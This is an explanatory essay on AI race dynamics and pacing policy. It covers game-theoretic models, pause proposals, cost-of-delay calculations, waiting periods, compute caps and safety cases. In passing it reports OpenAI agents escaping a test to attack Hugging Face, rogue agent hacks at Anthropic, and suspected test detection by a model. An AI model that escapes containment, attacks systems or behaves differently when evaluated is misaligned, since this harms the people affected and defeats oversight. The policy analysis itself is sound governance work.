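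Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in an assurance game, and they think countries could verify compliance with an agreement. They say that verifying limits on AI in general would fail because civilian and military uses look alike and inspectors would see too many secrets. But they argue, as do Barnett and Scher, that a superintelligence project would for now be large enough to stand out.

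The argument works best against people who hold both assumptions. It is weaker against a government that wants an ordinary technological edge and doubts that superintelligence is close. An example in the paper shows how a state that fears superintelligence might still build it. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building it to below 10%.

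### How much risk turns one game into the other

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely disaster must be to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Winning is worth W, disaster is worth −D, and everyone gets 0 if nobody builds. If the probability of disaster is r, a country that builds alone can expect a payoff of (1 − r)W − rD. This is negative when r is above W/(W + D), so a country would then rather hold back if its rival does.

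The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good. It doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a country can lose only if its rival builds. But a country that fears losing needs more trust in its rival before it holds back.

A commenter on the post objected that W could be as large as D, since the winner might control the whole future and a leader might personally hope to escape ageing. There is also no reason to expect governments to agree on r. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a government that puts the risk at 20% is in an assurance game, while a rival that puts it at 2% still wants to race. Shared evidence about the danger might change the rival's mind, but inspections wouldn't. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon,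 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, likewise concludes that countries will keep accelerating until they can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

Company leaders have described their position as an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that at Davos in January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. Their answers are weak evidence, because a company that planned to cheat would have reason to say the same.

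### Races without a finish line

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race ends when one team builds its AI, but real developers release a model and start on the next one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that continues in this way, between two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate slower than a firm's top speed. When the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

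If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can settle into keeping pace with safety, and racing at full speed forever is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are stable, as in an assurance game. In one of the paper's examples from this middle range, a leader whose rival never slows down earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once. It therefore races, although both firms would do better if both slowed.

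Faster safety progress, more patient firms, and greater danger all make restraint easier to sustain. But the firms in the model care only about their own profits, so a risk that fell mainly on the public would do little to slow them.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also reaches different results about information from the 2013 model, because its firms can watch each other and respond, while the teams in the 2013 model choose only once. When firms can hide new capabilities until release, one that breaks a tacit truce has time to build a lasting lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, a long enough delay in detection makes restraint impossible to sustain. Embedded evaluators who reported on unreleased models would shorten that delay.

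Monitoring rivals more closely doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops can never restart, so each firm would like the other to stop first. With moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse by encouraging each firm to wait for the other. Very fast detection makes early stopping stable again. People planning to open up AI research to rivals need to account for this effect.

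*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes, in its version with hidden capabilities, that an AI model creates no risk until its release. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so the paper may understate the danger of secrecy. It also assumes that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two equal players, similarly fixes the rate at which they learn about safety. Neither paper can therefore settle whether a pause would produce better methods of control.

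### A single prize, and safety that costs speed

In the 2013 model, only one developer can win the prize, and a developer may consider losing as bad as a disaster. If the winner had to share its gains, losing would be less bad, which amounts to lower enmity in the model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to one such arrangement, in which AI firms promise to share extraordinary profits.

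Being first may also be worth less than the model assumes. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its customers. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also delay release to learn from a rival's experiments, in which case competition slows deployment.

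Companies that invest in safety don't always lose the race, either. Drug companies want to be first to market, but they haven't raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. Similar pressure on AI developers would reduce the advantage of skimping on safety, even without a treaty.

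Where the trade-off remains, competition can lead firms to race toward a goal even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this happens once an industry has more than a certain number of firms. Firms also hurry because they discount the future, meaning they prefer profits now to profits later. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this effect from that of the contest. A company with no rivals would still discount the future, so a truce between companies wouldn't remove every incentive to go fast.

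### What people do in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race game in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

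The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks than those who were ahead.

These patterns fit the idea that a comfortable lead lets a player be cautious, and that restraint depends on seeing the other side show it. They fit less well with the hope that rivals will cooperate once they learn how dangerous the race is. However, the patterns come from an exploratory analysis done after the original predictions failed. Also, a player's unsafe choices put only their own winnings at risk, and players might have been more careful if a disaster had destroyed both players' winnings.

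*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier language models on the same game and found that their strategies were more extreme than people's. A government that used such models to rehearse negotiations could therefore misjudge how human rivals would act.

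## The 2023 call for a six-month pause and the cost of delay

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, made an early public attempt to stop the race. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest public model, eight days earlier.

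### What the letter asked for

FLI asked the labs for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key actors. If they couldn't arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit them. Developers would also help policymakers set up regulators, track large pools of compute, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research. Work on existing models could continue.

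The threshold was hard to apply because FLI didn't say whether "more powerful than GPT-4" referred to training compute, test scores or something else. A company doesn't know exactly how capable a model will be before training it, so a workable rule would probably have to limit compute. Six months was also very little time for such a long list of tasks.

The letter collected 31,810 signatures, but no leading developer paused and no government imposed a moratorium. FLI had pointed out that society had held back other technologies, including human cloning and heritable changes to human genes, but neither of those had a large industry behind it.

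Two leading developers paused some training in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI paused for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and that Anthropic paused for several weeks after incidents of its own. Each company acted after an incident and decided for itself when to resume, whereas FLI had wanted all developers to stop together before anything went wrong.

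### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter appeal. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that it sought a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023.

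The 2023 pause would have applied to the next generation of models and could have ended after six months. The 2025 prohibition would let companies keep improving their models for now, but it has no end date and might never be lifted if scientists kept disagreeing. It also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build superintelligence. FLI didn't say where ordinary progress ends and developing superintelligence begins, and that line gets harder to draw as AI models do more of the work of improving AI.

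A broader group signed the second appeal. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon among the signatories, and the AI Safety Newsletter counted five Nobel laureates. More than 134,000 people had signed by August 2026. A commenter on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cited a poll in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Public support matters to politicians, but it doesn't show that a ban would work.

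### What to do with the extra time

Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what developers would do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He writes that studying them to learn about the alignment of later systems felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he considered current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what goes wrong and how to prevent it. He now wants the extra time, but by pacing development rather than halting it.

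His objection is a good one for alignment research. But much of FLI's list consisted of institutions, and governments don't need a dangerous model to set up a regulator or write a liability law. They could have started on both in 2023 even without a pause, which is a better reason to doubt that the pause was necessary.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the risk that an extra month of pause adds with the risk it removes. While a lab pauses, its existing models still carry some risk, w, each month. A month of safety research removes a share, m, of the total risk from later development, H. An extra month therefore adds about w and removes about m × H, so the paper recommends waiting only if m × H is larger than w.

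Suppose, as an illustration, that each month of delay adds 0.1 percentage points of risk (w), and that the risk research could reduce (H) is 10%. If research removes 5% of H each month (m), it lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, five times what the delay adds. If research removes only 0.5%, it lowers the risk by 0.05 points, which is less than the delay adds, so the pause makes things worse. If Amodei is right, m was close to zero in 2023 and is much higher now.

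### Catching up when the pause ends

A pause on training does not stop chip factories, and researchers can keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ends, developers could use all the new chips and algorithms at once. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that the resulting jump in capability could be riskier than steady progress, and that people would have missed the chance to learn from the weaker models in between.

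The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. If a company's compute doubled every six months, its first training run after a six-month pause could be twice as large as the last one before it. After a two-year pause, it could be sixteen times as large. A doubling is not much more than an ordinary step between models, so the objection is weak against the pause that FLI requested but much more serious for a long one.

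If developers caught up after the pause, they would be roughly where they would have been without it, and safety researchers would have had the extra months. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much those researchers could learn without the models the pause had delayed. Governments could also make the jump after the pause smaller by limiting chip production or by raising the permitted size of training runs in stages. Algorithms are harder to limit because researchers can develop ideas on paper and test them in small experiments.

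### Enforcement, and rivals who carry on

FLI wanted a verifiable pause but proposed no inspector and no penalty. Bostrom writes that without them, work might move underground or to less careful developers, and an exemption for national security might push it into the military. He adds that signatories to an international pause might cheat or accuse one another of cheating. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint about the companies' pauses in 2026, telling Nolan that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

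Better enforcement answers this objection, and Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty partly to provide it. But Bostrom worries that strong enforcement could push the world in a totalitarian direction, and that a temporary ban could become permanent once no country was left where AI development could continue.

A developer can pause alone without any enforcement, but only for as long as its lead lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up. If the leader pauses at the best moment to work on safety, it has about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. The model takes the catch-up time as an input, so the result mostly shows that a leader needs to know that time before it pauses. Bostrom finds this sort of pause relatively attractive because it expires by itself. He also thinks the leading companies are only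 months apart, and that it is unclear which is ahead.

A joint pause would not run out in this way, but it would need penalties for cheating if the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma rather than an assurance game.

### The cost of a year's delay: an illustration

Even a pause that worked perfectly would do some harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If those cures arrive a year late, some people will die who would otherwise have lived.

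A hypothetical example shows how much a delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe to benefit a person alive today. Suppose the person has a 1% chance of dying each year, a safe superintelligence would end this risk completely, and a failed one would kill everyone. If developers launch now, the person survives with probability 1 − p, where p is the chance of catastrophe. If developers wait a year and reduce that chance to q, the person must first live through the year, so the probability of survival is 0.99 × (1 − q). Waiting is better for that person only if q is lower than p by at least about one percentage point.

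The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Cut in catastrophe risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI ends a 1% yearly risk of death | 1 percentage point |
| AI only halves that risk | 0.5 points |
| The person is a healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07% yearly risk | 0.07 points |
| The person is frail, with a 5% yearly risk | 5 points |
| Only humanity's survival counts, and other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction | 0.1 points |

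These figures are approximate and shrink if catastrophe is very likely. When p is 50%, for example, the person in the first row needs a cut of only half a percentage point, because an earlier launch is less likely to lead to their being cured.

Bostrom puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, so a six-month delay would lead to at most 31 million deaths. To save as many lives as it lost, the delay would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by about 0.4 percentage points. The 31 million figure assumes that AI would prevent every death and that a six-month pause would delay the cures by a full six months. If developers caught up quickly afterwards, the cures would arrive almost on time. Critics of a pause therefore can't argue both that developers would fully catch up in a sudden jump and that cures would arrive six months late.

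Whether a year of safety research could cut the risk from AI by one percentage point depends on how large the risk is to begin with. If a year of research removes a tenth of the risk, it lowers a 20% risk by two points and a 5% risk by half a point. Nobody has reliably measured either the risk or the share of it that a year of research would remove.

### Jones's model of growth against extinction

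AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger that would justify. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and that each year of using it carries a fixed chance, δ, of human extinction. In his model, humanity has to decide how many years to use it.

One more year adds a proportion g, here 10%, to everyone's consumption. It also puts everyone's life at risk. Jones measures that loss with v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Using AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

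δ × v ≤ g

If δ is 2%, the left side is already 12%, and humanity should not use the AI at all. If δ is 1%, the left side is 6%, and humanity should keep using it until v rises to 10.

How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, without limit. When γ is 2, there is a ceiling, and the average American already has six-sevenths of the greatest well-being that any amount of money could bring. These are the results when δ is 1%:

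| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

Jones describes his values for δ as "completely made up", so the 33% should not be read as a recommendation. But the table does show that two people who agree about the danger can reach opposite conclusions because they value extra wealth differently. Jones adds that poor people might reasonably accept more risk than rich people, since they have more to gain from higher consumption.

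In a second model, humanity faces the danger only once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
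| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For anyone with a risk aversion (γ) of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly changes how much extinction risk is worth accepting, but halving the death rate changes it greatly. Lower mortality and lower extinction risk both reduce the chance of dying, so neither loses value as people grow richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on medical advances, and much less on economic growth.

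The second model compares using AI with never using it, so its 29% limit means only that accepting a smaller risk is better than going without AI forever. It does not mean that a 25% risk today is better than a 5% risk in ten years. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work reduces the danger. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024) added pauses to the model and, after a 2025 correction to its code, found that a pause was worthwhile under some assumptions.

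### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2013 race model, makes the length of the wait the main question. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His calculation counts only people who are already alive. They have 40 years left on average, and he assumes that superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a chance x of killing everyone raises life expectancy when

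(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets developers wait while safety work reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year. These are some of the waits that maximise life expectancy:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
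| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

People gain little by waiting if safety progress is very slow, and they don't need to wait long if it is very fast. The longest waits come when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

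Bostrom's model overstates the harm of short delays. To give people an average of 40 more years, he assumes that 2.5% of them die each year. The actual rate is about 0.75% of the world's population, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are far from old age. If risk falls by 10% a year, his formula makes some delay worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 6% using the actual death rate, compared with about 19% using his.

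The results also change if people care less about the distant future. Discounting future years at 3% lowers the 97% limit to about 44%, since most of the 1,400 years lie far ahead. Risk aversion has a smaller effect than in Jones's model. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, with the same 3% discounting and life after AI twice as good as before, a typical degree of risk aversion changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 1.1 years. Jones applies risk aversion to money, which soon stops adding much to a good life, while Bostrom applies a much milder version to years of life.

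In a later version of the model, the rate of safety progress changes over time. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. He assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If such a system existed today with a 20% risk, the best pause would be about 1.3 years. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment.

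On Bostrom's view, FLI asked for its pause much too early. Amodei agrees about 2023, but he wants to slow down before superintelligence exists, whereas Bostrom would often speed up until it does. Bostrom's plan works only if the finished system stays contained while researchers study it. OpenAI agents escaped during a test and attacked Hugging Face, which is a reason to do more of that research on weaker systems.

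### Whether future people count

Counting future generations usually strengthens the case for delay. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* disputes the usual argument, which is that extinction would prevent all future human lives, so even a small reduction in its probability outweighs earlier cures for people alive today. On that argument, the relevant risk of waiting is that something else destroys humanity in the meantime, as in the last row of the illustration. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk from AI against the risk from other causes. It finds that accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish people should accept a higher risk because they will die soon anyway.

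In Jones's model, giving future generations more weight can raise the acceptable risk from AI. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI has no effect on death rates. If AI halves death rates, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. But this again compares AI now with no AI ever. Later generations would still get almost all of that gain after a twenty-year delay, so the 91% figure is not a reason to avoid one.

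Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*) rejects the argument from future generations in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He grants that it would be an absolute disaster for eight billion people if AI systems replaced humanity, but he thinks there could still be a vast number of future lives, because the AI systems could have lives of their own. Readers who doubt that AI systems can have lives worth living, or who care specifically about humanity, will not accept this. Barnett (2026) bases his case for speed on medicine and prosperity for people alive today, which is also where Bostrom's calculation starts.

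In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's starting point leaves out most of what matters, including future generations, what people actually want, and whether they consent. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* wrote that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this perspective all things considered, but had worked out its consequences because it may be part of a more plausible view.

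Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, much as FLI did in 2025. Even a fair vote would leave a conflict of interest between frail people and healthy young people. In the illustration, a year's delay must reduce the risk about seventy times as much to be worthwhile for the frail person as for the healthy 20-year-old.

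## Slowing from inside the industry: the 2026 staff statement and Anthropic's delay

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for a way to slow their own work. In their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools, in both technology and governance, for controlling how fast automated AI development moves. The statement had 1,386 signatures by September.

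This was a more modest demand than the Future of Life Institute's in 2023. The staff wanted the means to slow down in case the world needed to, so people who favoured full speed for now could also sign. Several leaders at competing AI companies did: Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

The signatories gave competition as the reason for going to a government. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They did not quite claim that nobody can slow down alone, although people often read the statement that way, and Anthropic delayed a training run on its own four months later. Leo Gao of OpenAI made the stronger claim in a personal comment, writing that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

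A public statement can help by itself in an assurance game, where each side prefers restraint if the other shows it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. But signing is easy, and staff don't decide what their company does.

The statement left the tools undefined. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained of pacing that "no one knows what that means", and added that opponents could therefore accuse its supporters of wanting things they didn't want. By then several groups had begun to propose tools. Within about a week of the statement, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had set out options for the United States in *How to pace the US frontier*, and argued that the government could order a slowdown immediately with little preparation. Most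 proposals since then use a waiting period, a cap on research compute, or a ban on models that lack a convincing safety case.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period lets a company train a new model but stops it, for a fixed time, from using that model to improve later ones. This gives testers time to look for faults and slows the cycle in which each model helps build the next.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how this could work:

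1. A legislature sets the length of the wait, perhaps 10 days at first and as many as 90 later.
2. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. It sends an auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint of the exact weights.
3. Until the wait is over, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing, though they may carry on training it.
4. Staff may then use the checkpoint for other work inside the company.

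The hash records which weights the developer filed and when, without revealing them to the auditor. The rule covers any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a company can't avoid the wait by making many small improvements. A developer that wrongly declares a model exempt faces a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that is already causing harm.

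Checking the filing date is easy, but confirming that nobody used the model during the wait is much harder. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) lists several ways to cheat. A company could run the new model on chips the auditor cannot see. It could offer the model to outside customers, have it do AI research there, and bring the results back. It could also use a rival's public model for its own research. An auditor would therefore need an account of all the company's chips and what they were doing.

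A short wait may also miss the worst faults. annawang expects problems with swarms of agents, long tasks and memory to take longer to appear, and thinks the wait may need to lengthen as models improve.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), proposes that companies be barred from using a model to help build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Outsiders would then see what the companies have, and ordinary use would expose faults that testers had missed. But a company that judged a model too dangerous to release could not use it for research at all, which would give it a reason to release the model anyway.

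### Research compute caps

A research compute cap limits how much processing power a company may spend on making its models more capable. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project have worked out the most detailed version. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, start with bookkeeping:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the person responsible, the hours used, the type of chip and, for research, the code and data.
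2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs into those that raise capabilities and those that don't. A job that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes a random sample of the projects it has classed as harmless.
4. An outside auditor checks the records.

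With trustworthy records, a company or a government can set a cap. Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with these invented figures:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Raising capabilities, including customer data reused for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
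| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the compute released from research goes to customers, so the company can still earn money from it.

A company could evade the cap by doing research on someone else's chips or labelling capabilities work as safety work. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. They think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company under a 15% cap might really be using 21%. They also want companies to make the disclosures in documents where a false statement has legal consequences, such as financial reports.

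In a blog post introducing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up something more durable.

How much a cap slows research depends on how far researchers can make up for scarce compute with more or better ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

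(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In Dean and Larsen's example, research compute falls to about 30% of its former level. If labour stayed the same, software would progress at 58% of its former pace (0.3^0.45). The actual slowdown would be larger, because AI agents do some of the labour and also need compute. Tadepalli also uses the model to dispute METR's estimate that AI assistance accounts for 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Once the growth in the company's research compute is included, AI's share falls below half, which makes a limit on compute look more useful.

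Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to ask whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers early on cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one version of the model and from 25% to 14% in another. The best rule that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better. Dean and Larsen would do nearly the reverse, taking compute from capabilities research and giving most of it to customers. But Gan's regulator can delay each new capability only up to a deadline, so the model can show little benefit from a long slowdown. Gan also assumes that more compute reliably produces more knowledge about safety, which is one of the main points in dispute.

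In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a compute cap about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a long wait has more effect later, when AI models do more of the work. They would combine the two if politics allowed, and otherwise push for whichever was more feasible.

### Blocking models that lack a safety case

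A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under this kind of rule, a company writes one before it deploys a model, and outside auditors examine it. If it doesn't convince them, the company must stop until it has dealt with their concerns.

This rule targets risk directly, while days of waiting and hours of compute are only proxies for it. Lifland and colleagues called a ceiling on risk, enforced by outside assessors, their best guess at the ideal system. It would give a company a reason to choose slower but safer designs, and let it speed up when it had a strong case. Their example was a limit of 1% existential risk per month. A company that used its full allowance every month would run an 11% risk over a year, so even a working ceiling could permit a great deal of danger.

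The AI Futures Project nonetheless opposes relying on safety cases now. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on personal judgement while under heavy commercial pressure to approve, and the same risky development would probably continue with the auditors' approval. A company could get round such a rule without lying, by choosing favourable tests and disputing the others. The evidence would be weaker still if the model could detect when it was being tested, as the AI Security Institute suspects GPT-6.2 Astra often can.

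Westover thinks the rule would fail even if auditors could always detect a dangerous deployment. A spy can steal algorithms from a company that never deploys anything dangerous. The rule also takes effect only when the danger is close, and stopping then may be harder than expected. Rivals will find a promise to stop later hard to believe, whereas a company that slows down now shows it is serious by giving something up. Companies would also have a reason to avoid any test in which their model might behave badly.

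Westover also warns that safety cases might hold development back for too long. This is compatible with the fear that they would approve everything, because an unreliable assessment can err in either direction. As stopgaps, he suggests barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or capping research compute at 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or even at zero. These limits also rest on judgement, but an auditor can check whether a company has kept to them without first settling how dangerous a model is.

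### Amodei's two essays

Amodei took up the staff's phrase in September. Besides the acceleration of AI research, the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. He thought that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He proposed three steps:

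1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access close to that of an employee. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
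3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei described them as the step that makes any promise about pace verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

His November essay outlined an American law to meet these aims. As Lifland quotes it, companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Evaluators would have a legal right to access. The government could block a release, and even internal training or use, through a defined administrative process.

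The speed limit in the essay is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei describing it as "a control rod" for the automation loop. To pace frontier development more broadly, Amodei would block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. He considers this more promising than a research compute cap. Lifland disagrees, for much the same reasons as Westover, but supports giving the government power to block models. He expects disputes over its decisions, but prefers them to letting companies weigh the public's risk against their own benefits.

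*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

### What Anthropic and its rivals have done

In February 2026, seven months before the first essay, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Since then, it has held back through individual decisions, which it can change.

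Anthropic first brought in independent evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its assessments. The company was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

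METR's heavily redacted November report was an early trial of the arrangement. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, reveal that there were redactions and say which findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that information is missing, but have to trust METR about what that information implies.

Anthropic then delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company had decided to demand a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, including better protection of the model's weights. No incident had prompted the delay, and Lotz reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers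 from capabilities to safety.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for capabilities research. That is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants the law to require.

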